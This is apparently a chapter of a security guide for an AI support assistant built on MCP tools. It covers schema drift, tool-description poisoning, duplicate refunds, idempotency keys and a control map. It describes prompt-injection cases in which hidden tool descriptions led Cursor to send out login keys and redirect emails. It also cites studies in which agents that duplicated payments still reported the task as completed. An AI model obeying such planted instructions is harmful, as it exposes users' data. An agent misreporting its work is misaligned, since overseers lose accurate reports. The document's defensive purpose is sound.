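Schema drift is a change in a tool's description, arguments or results after the team reviewed the system against an earlier version. A tool's schema, in the broad sense used here, consists of the names, types, units and meanings of its arguments and results. In `issue_refund`, for example, `amount` is the sum to return to the customer's card, in whole cents. A check in the application server works only if its developers know what the tool will do with the call, and drift can make that knowledge out of date even if the application's own code stays the same.

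Programs can usually check only the names and types in a schema. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, includes a weather tool that returns a temperature. Its type is "number", and the unit, Celsius, appears only in the description. If the provider switched to Fahrenheit, 22.5 would become 72.5, which would also pass the type check.

### Where drift comes from

| Source of the change | Example in the support assistant | Does the tool's definition change? |
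|---|---|---|
| The provider improves the tool in good faith | The payment company moves from cents to dollars to match its other products | Often, but sometimes only the code changes |
| Somebody alters the tool to do harm after the business approved it | A translation tool's new description tells the model to include the customer's record in the text | Yes, unless the attacker changes only the code |
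| The business moves to a new model | `issue_refund` has an optional note that appears on the card statement. The old model left it blank, but the new one writes the customer's reasons there | No |

A hostile change can come from someone who takes over an honest provider's host name. Ox Security, a security vendor, examined 5,095 host names from three public registries of MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that over 2% of them, more than 100, no longer led anywhere. Some were for sale, and a buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there.

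The model change counts as drift because the team reviewed the tool and the model together. The business can delay the change by staying on one model version, but only until the model host retires that version.

A tool that was malicious from the start has not drifted. *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) gives an example in which attackers publish an MCP server under a name one character away from that of a popular server.

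Comparing a tool with its approved version won't reveal an attack that was already there at approval, so only the first review can catch it.

### AC-06: cents become dollars

Suppose the payment provider runs `issue_refund` on its own MCP server and takes amounts in cents, so the model sends 4000 to refund a customer $40.00. Overnight, the provider switches to dollars, but the application server keeps using the definition it stored the day before.

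| Step | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends | 4000 | 4000 |
| Type check (a positive whole number) | Passes | Passes |
| The application server's approval check | Reads $40, no approval needed | Reads $40, no approval needed |
| The tool pays | $40 | $4,000 |

Type checks miss changes of meaning because 4000 is a valid value in either cents or dollars. The server's cumulative refund limit and daily circuit breaker also fail, because both count the payment as $40. The provider's confirmation may repeat 4000, which matches the request. With 270 automatic refunds, the business would overpay by 270 × $3,960 = $1,069,200 a day, while its log showed an ordinary total of $10,800.

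A provider that refuses to refund more than the original charge would stop this payment, but it would not stop the earlier $4 outage credit from being paid out as $400, because the original charge was also $400.

Giving the model the new definition solves only part of the problem. The model would probably send 40 for a $40 refund, and the customer would get the right amount. But for a $400 refund it would send 400. The application server would still read that as $4, so it would pay the refund without asking staff.

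### Descriptions as instructions

A language model uses a tool's description as guidance on when and how to call the tool, so rewording the description can change the model's behaviour, even though it wouldn't affect a conventional program. Suppose a provider changes "Refund a charge" to "Refund a charge when a customer is dissatisfied". The code and types stay the same, but the assistant may start refunding people who only wanted to complain.

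MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a post by an operator of MCP servers, argues that ordinary versioning does not address schema drift. It also cites a study that found significant mismatches between description and code in about 13% of 10,240 MCP servers. When the two don't match, a model can follow the description closely and still misuse the tool.

An attacker can use a tool's description for indirect prompt injection. *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, reports two experiments with the programming assistant Cursor. In one, hidden instructions in the description of a tool for adding numbers led Cursor to send the user's private login keys to the tool's owner. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full arguments.

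In the other experiment, the researchers connected both the adding tool and a trusted email tool. The adding tool's description led Cursor to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The same redirection would fail in the support assistant once the server supplies the address for `send_email`.

Both descriptions were malicious from the start. Invariant also warned of "rug pulls", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, but did not test one in that post. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) gives a secondhand account of another Invariant demonstration, in which a tool offering a random fact of the day later changed its description and caused an assistant to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker.

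These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against a 2026 model. The support team should still review tool descriptions as carefully as code. *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), by one of Invariant's researchers, recommends giving the descriptions the same scrutiny as user input.

### Notices of changed tools

The Model Context Protocol's notice for changed tools is a weak safeguard. Under the July 2026 rules, a server's tool list can change over time, and a server that has declared support for change notices "should" send one but is not required to. Those rules are still current, since Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets the next release for 30 March 2027.

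The server may send the notice only to clients that have asked for it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived stream and lists the kinds of change it wants to follow. The server then confirms which of those it supports, and tool changes might not be among them.

The notice does not include the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. In the official TypeScript software kit, updating only a tool's description sends a notice, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*. Each tool list also includes a suggested time that clients may keep it, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

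MCProspero wrote in March 2026 that most clients did not handle these notices, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Some may have added support since then.

A hostile server can change a tool's description without sending a notice. A client that passes the new list straight to the model after every notice is also at risk, because it delivers an altered description sooner than a client that ignores notices. When a notice arrives, the support team should compare the old and new definitions and keep the changed tool away from the model until somebody has reviewed it.

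### Pinning the reviewed definition

Pinning means approving one exact version of a tool and refusing any other. A version number is not enough, because the provider chooses it and can change the tool without updating it. MCP's standard tool definition also has no version field. The server can report its own name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *mcp types* warns that this information is unverified and must never be used for security.

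Invariant recommends a hash, a short fingerprint of a text that in practice changes whenever the text does. The support business could use one like this:

1. A reviewer fetches the tool's definition with the same credentials as the assistant, since a server may offer different tools to callers with different permissions. The reviewer reads the whole definition, including the description and the format of the results.
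2. The application server puts the definition into a fixed form, so that a different order of fields does not matter, and stores its hash with the approval.
3. Whenever the server fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again before the model receives the definition.
4. If the hash differs, the server disables the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new versions side by side.

MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal to make MCP servers publish a hash for every tool. The proposal was still open in May 2026, but the business can compute its own hashes in the meantime. The business should not rely on published hashes alone, because a hostile server could publish a new hash along with the altered tool.

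If the business runs the tool itself, it can also pin the code. It should name an exact package version and check the hash of the files, because a configuration set to "latest" installs whatever the publisher released most recently. The business should also pin the model version and test again before changing it.

The drawback is that even a corrected typo disables a tool until somebody reviews the change. With dozens of outside tools, reviewers may develop approval fatigue, which is a good reason to connect only the tools the business needs.

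### Checks that catch a change of meaning

In AC-06, a hash reveals the switch to dollars only if the provider also updates the definition. If only the code changes, the hash still matches, so the business needs to check what the tool actually does.

A contract test makes a known call and checks for a known result. For instance, the provider's test system might hold a $50.00 charge that the team created earlier. The test refunds 1250 and expects $37.50 to remain. After the switch from cents to dollars, the tool would try to refund $1,250, and the test would fail. The charge has to predate the switch because, if the test created a new charge of 5000 each time, both amounts would be in dollars, 3750 would remain, and the test would still pass.

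The team should run this test every day and before each release. It can still miss a change made between runs, or one that reaches the live system before the test system.

Putting the unit in the field name helps make a non-malicious change visible. If the argument is `amount_cents`, a provider that switches to dollars has to rename it or leave a name that is obviously wrong. The business can't choose the provider's names, but it can use `amount_cents` in its own code and convert the provider's value in one place.

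A renamed field causes an error only if the receiving side is strict. Both arguments and results need validation, which should reject unknown fields. JSON Schema, the format MCP uses for tool definitions, allows extra fields unless the developer forbids them. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that host applications lacked ways to verify the model's output before acting on it. The MCP specification recommends that clients validate results against the tool's declared format, if it has one.

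Strict validation also helps with privacy. If `get_customer` starts returning a home address, the server rejects the record before the address reaches the model's input. However, providers often consider extra fields harmless, so a strict client will sometimes stop working after a routine update. That is acceptable for refunds, but for `search_docs` the server could discard the unknown field and continue.

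Limits on plausible values must not depend on a number whose unit may have changed. A maximum of $500 per refund, set in the provider's account settings, would stop the $4,000 payment. The business can also compare incoming charges with its price list. If a monthly charge that used to arrive as 4000 arrives as 40, it won't match any listed price, and the server should stop.

When one of these checks fails, the model should not get another attempt. MCP recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments, which works well for a mistyped date. But if the error message includes the maximum of 500, the model may resubmit the refund with that amount, and the customer will receive $500. The server should instead disable the refund tool, alert its owner and tell the customer that staff will handle the refund.

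### Where pinning cannot help

A customer can pin the definition of an MCP server, but a publisher that hosts the server can change the code behind that definition at any time. Ox Security's November 2026 report, *Plug and Pray*, suggests that this gap is common. The company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October, including software packages, MCP servers and agent skills (written instructions for agents). Infosecurity Magazine reports that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so nobody else could verify the code.

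The report also found that 82% were malicious in their first observed version, which left no clean version for comparison. Infosecurity Magazine does not specify the base for this percentage, but it is presumably the components that Ox had already identified as malicious, or only the MCP servers among them. It can hardly be all the components, since about 445,000 of them would then be malicious. It is also unlikely to be all MCP servers, since VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) flagged nearly 8% of the servers it examined as potentially malicious.

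On that reading, pinning could have exposed the change in at most 18% of the malicious components Ox observed. The true share that turned malicious later may be higher, because a component altered before Ox first saw it would count as malicious from the start. The exact percentages also deserve some caution because Ox sells security products and decided itself what counted as malicious.

A careful first review is therefore at least as important as pinning. Ox found prompt injection and tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, and a reviewer who reads the full description has a chance of noticing both. Code that the publisher hosts is harder to review. For `issue_refund`, the support business could run the tool itself and call the payment provider directly, so that the provider is the only outside party that can change what 4000 means.

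## Replay and duplicate effects

Even when both sides agree that 4000 means $40.00, the support business can pay the $40 twice. A duplicate effect is a real-world result, such as a payment or an email, that happens more times than intended, usually by accident. In a replay, somebody deliberately reuses a message that was valid once, such as a refund request or a staff approval. Some engineers use "replay" more widely. *Retrying HTTP Requests*, a draft from the internet standards body IETF, also applies the word to packets that network software re-sends automatically.

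The application server can keep a record of every action it has started or completed and check it before acting. If a refund is already in the record, the server returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again. This helps with both deliberate replays and accidental duplicates, even though the server can't detect motive, provided it can tell a repeated refund from a new one.

### AC-07: a refund with no reply

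Suppose the application server sends the payment provider a request to refund $40 and gets no response within 30 seconds. The request may never have arrived. The provider may have paid, but the network lost the confirmation. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the provider will pay in another minute. The server can't tell which of these happened, so sending the request again may refund the customer twice, while giving up may leave the customer with nothing.

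Suppose the business has grown to 20,000 refunds a month, averaging $40, and the network loses the provider's reply after payment in 1% of cases. With one automatic retry, the server pays 20,000 × 0.01 = 200 refunds twice, which costs 200 × $40 = $8,000 a month. The 30-day limit on unapproved refunds doesn't prevent this, because the retry happens after that check, in the code that contacts the provider. A provider that caps refunds at the original charge would refuse a second full refund, but it would still pay a $4 outage credit on a $400 plan twice.

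An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a customer's plan to "annual" is idempotent, but paying a refund is not. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, classifies the request methods GET, PUT and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST, the usual method for creating a payment. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that a client can safely retry an idempotent request if the first one may not have arrived. According to ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, the standard says clients should not automatically retry other requests unless repeating them is known to be safe or the original is known not to have taken effect. The standard forbids proxies, which relay web traffic, to retry them automatically.

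### Checking before a retry

The server could ask the provider whether the refund exists before sending it again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this cannot always work:

1. Suppose an agent can only check and wait, and it always completes the task eventually if the original request never arrived.
2. It must then send the request again at some point.
3. Now suppose that the original request was only slow, and takes effect after that point.
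4. Until the agent sends the second request, every check gives the same answer in both situations, so it sends the second request in both.
5. The slow request then takes effect too, and the action happens twice.

The argument fails if the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in transit, because it can wait that long and then check, though few services publish such a limit. Li tested this approach in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that can lose, delay or repeat requests. When requests were always 90 seconds late, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84%, and an average run took 50 simulated minutes.

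The same study shows that better models prevent only some duplicates. Six frontier models repeated an action in only 0.5% of runs when the reply was lost but a check could reveal that the action had completed. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the first request was still in transit. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs, and the models received no error to react to. Automatic retries by ordinary code reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

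The business can't rely on the assistant to report the problem either. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Customers are also probably less likely to report an extra $40 than a missing $40.

### When the model plans the step again

Code that retries a request normally sends the same text, but a model may plan the step again. After a timeout, it could word the note on the card statement differently, or decide to deduct one day of June and refund $38.67 instead of $40. A server that recognises repeated calls by comparing their text would treat the retry as a new refund.

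*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in software that returns an agent to a saved checkpoint after a crash. In its example, an agent transfers $500 to Bob, using a reference number that the model wrote. The agent then contacts Bob's receipt service, which Bob has designed to crash it. The software restores the agent to the moment before the transfer, the model writes a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another $500 without his having to copy any message.

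The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The researchers used one model and a simulated bank, so the result shows that the attack works but not how often it would happen. They also collected user complaints about tool side effects in 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges and duplicate emails. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool's action would happen exactly once.

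*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models propose the same action again when its outcome is uncertain. The models did so in 39.8% of 10,152 simulated runs, and in 58% of the runs with a lost acknowledgement. These rates are not directly comparable with Li's 0.5%, because Li counted completed duplicates, gave the agents ways to check most actions, and told them to act exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates in Li's study rose from 12% to 22% for the faults that a check could resolve.

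There is little evidence from live systems. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes one incident, on 1 May 2026. An agent service received an automatic message and started work, but a proxy reported to the sender that the request had failed. The sender repeated the message eight seconds later. The developers added a cache the same day that recognises identical messages from one sender for 30 seconds. This catches retries by code, but would miss a request reworded by a model. There seems to be no published figure for how often agents in production repeat real payments, so $8,000 a month is only an illustration.

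### Idempotency keys step by step

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver performs the action once however often the request arrives. For the $40 refund, it works like this:

1. The model returns a call to `issue_refund`. The application server checks the business's rules, creates a random key and saves it with the charge, the amount and the reason for the refund.
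2. Only then does the server send the request, with the key attached. If the server crashes, it will find the record when it restarts and know that a refund may be under way.
3. The provider has not seen the key before. It pays the refund and stores the key with the arguments and the result.
4. The network loses the reply, so the server sends the same request with the same key.
5. The provider finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.
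6. The server marks the refund as paid and gives the result to the model.

The model does not need access to the key. If it repeats the refund call, the server finds the existing record and uses its key. If the new call is for $38.67, the server must not send that amount under the old key or create a new key. It should first determine the outcome of the $40 refund.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what each choice does when a check finds no sign of the action. Applied to the refund, their table gives the number of payments:

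| The server's choice | The request failed for good | The request is still in progress | The provider paid, but the check does not show it yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the key away from the model also prevents some mistakes in handling it. Liu and colleagues gave models an extra, invalid key alongside the right one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. In LIMBO, offering a key for every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, even though the models managed the keys. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first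 or changed it for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

### What the receiver has to do

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes common rules for receivers. It is an IETF draft, updated in October 2026 and not yet a standard, but payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use a header of that name. Under the draft, a receiver should reject a key that arrives again with different arguments. Stripe's documentation has the same rule, according to Li. Without this rule, the server could request $45 using the key of an earlier $40 refund and receive confirmation of a $45 payment that never happened.

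Two copies of a request can also arrive together. Both will pass if the provider checks them before recording either, as with the simultaneous refunds in AC-02. The provider's database must therefore accept each key only once. In the design from *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), the second copy waits for the first to finish and then gets the same receipt. The IETF draft instead recommends returning a "conflict" error while the first is still running. The application server should treat that error as "still working" and retry later with the same key, since a new key would allow the request to take effect twice.

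Receivers don't keep keys forever. If the provider deletes them after 24 hours and the application server is down over a weekend, a retry on Monday pays the refund again. The server should stop retrying well before the key expires and look up the refund instead. The draft recommends that receivers publish their expiry rules.

What the receiver stores after a failure also matters. An earlier version by Jena and Dalal (2025) advised receivers to return the original result even if it was an error. If a provider does this, a temporary fault could block the refund until the key expires. The 2026 version only calls for a response consistent with completing the request as the user intended, so the support team has to find out what its provider does.

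A key should be hard to guess. Otherwise, an attacker might send another client's key and receive that client's stored result. The draft recommends that the receiver combine the key with something about the client that only the receiver knows.

### Two equal refunds, both intended

Suppose a customer on the $400 annual plan is owed two $4 credits, one for an outage on Monday and one for another on Tuesday. The customer, charge and amount are identical, but the business wants to pay both.

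Some designs compute the key from the arguments. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses selected arguments and, by default, returns the earlier result for any match within 24 hours. If the assistant processes both credits on Wednesday, the customer gets only $4, and the assistant reports that both succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a time period to the computation. If the periods last ten minutes, a retry 30 seconds later has a 5% chance of falling into the next one and getting a new key. Two intended credits in the same period would still count as one.

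With a new random key for every call, the system would pay both credits, but it would also pay Monday's credit twice if the model repeated the call.

The two credits differ only in the reason for each payment, so the server's record has to include that reason. The server can list the outages that affected the customer and allow one credit for each. A second call for Monday's outage then matches the existing record, even if the model changes the wording or the amount. Goodwill payments have no outage to check against. If the model requests a second $4 as a goodwill credit, the server should show the earlier payment to a member of staff, who can judge better than the customer whether another is due.

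### Hints, and tools without keys

The Model Context Protocol lets a server label a tool with `idempotentHint` to indicate that repeating a call with the same arguments should have no further effect. Li notes that the label is only advisory. The tool's publisher sets it and the protocol doesn't enforce it, so a careless publisher could put it on a refund tool that issues another refund on every call. Even an accurate label doesn't cover a retry in which the model changes the amount. The support team should test the tool before allowing automatic retries. Li wants the protocol to add a standard argument for idempotency keys and a way to check the status of every action.

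Many tools don't accept an idempotency key. For these, the server can still record what it intends to do, check whether an action has already happened before retrying it, compare its records with the provider's afterwards, and reverse any duplicate it finds.

A check for the refund is conclusive only if it finds one, because a check that finds nothing may have run too early. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated about 30% of the non-idempotent actions they could check, compared with 13% of the actions they could not check. When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

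Recording the intended action gives the business something to investigate after a crash. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by interrupting an agent's tool calls at chosen moments. A system that saved records, used idempotency keys and later compared its records with the receiver's repeated none of 200 actions, while each of three simpler systems repeated 117. Without the comparison, the keys still prevented duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the system could not establish whether the action had happened.

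The complete system handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the least protected one. That slowdown would matter to a stock exchange, but not to a business that pays 20,000 refunds a month, which is fewer than one a minute.

Sometimes it will remain unclear whether an action took effect, and the business then has to choose between risking a missed action and risking a duplicate. A refund in this state can wait for staff, because the customer will ask about missing money and a duplicate is awkward to recover. A confirmation email can be sent again, since a second copy does little harm. An email containing a new password or a legal notice would need more thought.

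### AC-08: last week's approval

Suppose a long outage entitles the same customer to $150, and a member of staff approves the refund. The next week, the customer asks for $150 again. The application server looks for an approval with the right customer, charge and amount, finds last week's, and issues a second refund. Binding the approval to its exact details doesn't prevent this, because both requests have the same details. The provider also accepts the second refund, because the two total $300 and the charge was $400.

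To prevent this, every approval needs a single-use number. The server marks the number as used in the same database transaction that creates the refund's record and key, so two simultaneous requests cannot both claim it. The list of used approvals must stay on the server, outside any state that restoring an agent can roll back. Zheng and colleagues tested an approval service that checked only whether an approval was genuine, and it accepted a used one in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

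A single-use token can still fail to prevent a duplicate action if the server will issue another token for the same decision. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a system that remembered only used tokens issued a new one for each of the 4,036 repeated requests. Their own system, CapLease, keeps one permanent record for each confirmation by a user and links any later request for the same action to that record. It prevented every repeat in the test and took less than a millisecond per action on average. An ordinary server database with the same rules did equally well.

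If the network loses the provider's reply, the server has already used the approval, but the customer may not have the money. If the server refused all used approvals, it would never finish the refund. The server should allow retries of the refund that used the approval, with the original key, and reject any other refund submitted with the same approval.

An approval also needs an expiry time, perhaps 24 hours, because the facts behind it can change. Between approval and payment, the customer might recover the money through their bank, or another employee might refund part of the charge. The server should therefore apply its refund rules again just before the first attempt to pay. The business needs to decide which date the 30-day rule uses. If staff approve a refund on day 29 and the server tries to pay it on day 31, the check will block it unless the rule uses the date of the customer's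 request.

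## Mapping each abuse case to a control

Each of the eight abuse cases now has at least one control, but the controls are spread across the server's code, the search index and the payment provider's settings. A developer who tidies up `issue_refund` could delete a check without knowing that AC-08 depends on it. A control map guards against this by listing the controls for every abuse case, with each control's enforcement point, test and owner.

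### Three tables and a case number

OWASP's Abuse Case Cheat Sheet starts with a spreadsheet of three tables, which list features, abuse cases and countermeasures. Each abuse case has a number, the feature it affects, a severity score, the number of a countermeasure, and a decision to address the case or accept the risk. In the cheat sheet's example, an attacker uses a document upload feature to deliver an Office file with a malicious macro, and the countermeasure is to load each file into a parser, a program that checks its structure. The team copies every case it decides to address into the feature's specification, so developers can't call the feature finished until they have addressed it.

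The case numbers connect the spreadsheet to the code. A developer who writes the 30-day refund total marks it with a comment or an annotation such as `@AbuseCase(ids={"AC-02"})`, and can put the same number in the name of its test. A short script can then list the numbers that appear in the spreadsheet but not in the code. This list would reveal a deleted check but not one that somebody weakened while leaving the annotation in place, so the team also has to run the tests regularly. Some controls have no code to annotate. For example, the $500 maximum per refund is a field on the payment provider's settings page, so the team has to note its case number in the system's documentation.

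During the workshop, a security specialist suggests where to build each countermeasure (in the infrastructure, network, design or code), but none of the three tables has a column for the location. With an AI assistant, the location largely determines whether the control works. Server code can enforce a rule against emailing strangers, but the model may not follow that rule if it is only in the system prompt.

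The support team therefore adds some columns:

- where the control runs
- whether it holds if an attacker controls the model's output
- the sign of a failure, since a customer whose record leaks may never find out
- the repair, meaning how the business can undo the harm
- the test and the owner
- the residual risk, which a named person accepts

The residual risk column replaces the choice between addressing an abuse case and accepting it. Nearly every control leaves some risk, so the team usually applies a control and accepts the risk that remains.

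### If an attacker controls the model

To fill in the second new column, the team extends its earlier assumption about tool arguments and supposes that an attacker writes everything the model returns, including its replies. OWASP reports that Steve Wilson, who founded its LLM list, likewise wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

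The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view in ten principles for managing AI agent identity, published in October 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST admits that today's standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

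With the controls from the earlier sections in place, an attacker who controlled the model in a customer's chat could still do the following:

- read that customer's own record and tickets
- refund that customer's recent charges, up to $100 in 30 days without approval
- send up to five emails a day to that customer's own address, in any words
- write anything in the reply except links and images that lead outside the business

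The emails are probably the most dangerous, because a message from the real support address asking the customer to reply with a password would look genuine. Replacing `send_email` with the narrower `send_refund_confirmation` would remove most of this risk.

### The control map

The map is too wide for one page, so it appears in two halves. The first covers prevention.

| Case | Controls | Where they run | If an attacker controls the model |
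|---|---|---|---|
| AC-01 Record emailed to a stranger | Server supplies the recipient. Search leaves out strangers' tickets. Replies lose outside links and images | Application server, search query | Hold, but the attacker chooses the email's words |
| AC-02 Large refund split up | 30-day total for unapproved refunds | Code of `issue_refund`, in one database transaction | Holds, up to $100 |
| AC-03 Another customer's record | Customer number comes from the session. Database returns only that customer's rows | Application server, database | Hold |
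| AC-04 Another customer's ticket | Search condition on customer number and type of passage. Separate index for articles | Search query, index | Hold |
| AC-05 Approval claimed by the browser | Server accepts approvals only from a staff session, and only for a refund it has stored | Application server | Hold against a forged approval, but not against a false story told to staff |
| AC-06 Changed unit of money | Hash of the tool's definition. Daily contract test. $500 maximum per refund | Application server, test system, provider's settings | Hold |
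| AC-07 Refund paid twice | Idempotency key | Application server, payment provider | Holds if the server, not the model, records the reason for the refund |
| AC-08 Old approval used again | Single-use approval number. 24-hour expiry | Application server's database | Hold |

The second half covers what happens when prevention fails.

| Case | Sign of a failure | Repair | Test | Owner | Residual risk |
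|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-01 | Recipient differs from the account's address | None. Tell the customer | Call `send_email` with a stranger's address | Support tools developer | Misleading text reaches the right customer |
| AC-02 | Weekly list of customers with several refunds | Claim the money back | Request five $90 refunds at once | Payments developer | $100 per account every 30 days |
| AC-03 | Record's customer number differs from the session's | None. Tell the customer | Ask for record 20471 in the session of 20417 | Support tools developer | A stolen session opens its owner's record |
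| AC-04 | Passage's owner differs from the session's | None. Tell the customer | Search for a phrase found only in another customer's ticket | Search developer | Staff attach a ticket to the wrong account |
| AC-05 | Large refund without a staff approval | Claim the money back | Send `approved` from a customer's session | Payments developer | A stolen staff session, or a deceived member of staff |
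| AC-06 | Records differ from the provider's statement | Claim the money back | Refund 1250 on an old $50.00 test charge | Payments developer | A $4 credit pays $400 until the next test |
| AC-07 | Records differ from the provider's statement | Claim the money back | Drop the provider's reply, then retry | Payments developer | A retry after the key has expired |
| AC-08 | Two refunds under one approval | Claim the money back | Submit a used approval | Payments developer | Staff approve the same request twice |

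A real map would name people in the owner column, and someone with authority over the money or the personal data would sign for each residual risk. The last entry for AC-06 shows why this column is useful. A $4 credit that becomes $400 passes because it is under the $500 maximum, and if only the provider's code has changed, the daily test is the first control that would detect the error.

### Reading down the columns

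The customer's session is the most widely used control. The server uses it to choose the email's recipient (AC-01), the account whose refunds it adds up (AC-02), the record it fetches (AC-03) and the tickets it searches (AC-04). AC-05 depends on the same mechanism, because the server recognises staff by their sessions. A bug that occasionally mixed up two sessions would break the controls in all five rows, so the code that reads the session deserves the most careful review in the system.

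The server's record of refunds supports AC-02, AC-05, AC-07 and AC-08. The payments developer owns these four rows and AC-06, five of the eight in total, so the business should find a deputy before that developer goes on holiday.

AC-02 and AC-07 each rely on a single preventive control. For AC-07, that control also depends on the payment provider honouring the key, which the support team can test but can't enforce. Both rows can probably stay as they are because the losses are small, and the business can see them afterwards and ask for the money back. In the three privacy rows, the only repair listed is an apology, so those rows need a second preventive control more than the others do.

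The number of controls in a row does not reliably show whether it has a backup. AC-03 has a backup in its database filter. AC-05 also lists two conditions, but they form a single control because neither is enough without the other. Similarly, under NIST's principles, stopping the confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions together, according to Biometric Update.

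Each of the eight rows has at least one control that does not depend on the model behaving correctly. In the first version of the assistant, AC-01, AC-03 and AC-04 had no such control. The team could add a case that would still depend on the model alone, in which the assistant promises a customer a 90-day refund period that does not exist. Checks on tool calls cannot catch a false sentence in a reply. The server could limit the damage by displaying the policy from the help article beside any answer about refunds. The business still has to measure how often the model gets the policy wrong and decide whether to honour the promises.

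### Ten days of work

Suppose the team has built none of these controls yet and has ten developer-days before launch. It scores each row for seriousness, following the earlier ranking: 10 points for AC-01, 8 each for AC-03 and AC-04, 6 for AC-06, 4 each for AC-02, AC-05 and AC-08, and 2 for AC-07, for a total of 46. The points and the effort estimates below are invented.

| Work | Days | Rows covered | Points | Points per day |
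|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take recipient and customer number from the session | 3 | AC-01, AC-03 | 18 | 6.0 |
| Hash, daily test and maximum for the refund tool | 2 | AC-06 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Limit search to what the customer may read | 4 | AC-04 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 30-day refund total | 2 | AC-02 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Idempotency keys | 1 | AC-07 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Stored, single-use approvals | 5 | AC-05, AC-08 | 8 | 1.6 |

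A simple rule is to choose the controls that score the most points per day first and to break ties in favour of the more serious row. The team spends nine days on the session work, the refund tool checks and the search limit, and the last day on idempotency keys. This covers five rows and 34 of the 46 points, and no other selection that fits into ten days scores higher.

The rule produces a bad ranking if the table includes weak controls. An instruction in the system prompt never to reveal other customers' data takes half a day to write and test. It nominally covers AC-01, AC-03 and AC-04, worth 26 points, or 52 points per day, and would easily rank first. Before applying the rule, the team should therefore remove every control that fails when an attacker controls the model.

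It also goes wrong when several rows lead to the same harm. With two more days, the team could add the 30-day refund total and gain 4 points. But splitting a refund is only one of the three routes to $400 in the earlier attack tree, and closing it would delay an attacker by only 45 minutes. It is better to treat the refund total and the approvals as one item, which takes seven days and gains 12 points.

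Finally, controls earn points only for prevention. A daily comparison of the server's records with the provider's statement earns none, although it would expose both AC-06 and AC-07 within a day. It might well be the best use of the two spare days.

### Whether layers multiply

Vendors and security teams often defend a weak filter by adding another. If each of two filters misses 10% of attacks, the argument goes, the pair misses only 10% of 10%, or 1%. The correct formula is

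P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

The second factor equals 10% only if the filters fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. This is unlikely for two filters that both look for planted instructions in text. Both were probably trained on similar examples, and both will have trouble detecting an instruction in a rare language or one spread over several sentences.

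An invented test set shows how much this matters. It contains 900 ordinary attacks, of which each filter misses 2%, and 100 unusual ones, of which each misses 82%. Each filter then misses 18 + 82 = 100 attacks out of 1,000, which is the advertised 10%. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, the number that gets past both is

900 × 0.02² + 100 × 0.82² ≈ 0.4 + 67.2 = 67.6.

The pair misses about 6.8% of the attacks, nearly seven times the promised 1%.

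An attacker succeeds more often than this average because they can choose which attacks to send. Someone who has found that unusual wording works will send nothing else, and 67% of those attempts pass both filters. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of three gets through is about 96%. Adaptive attacks had much the same effect on the published defences described earlier.

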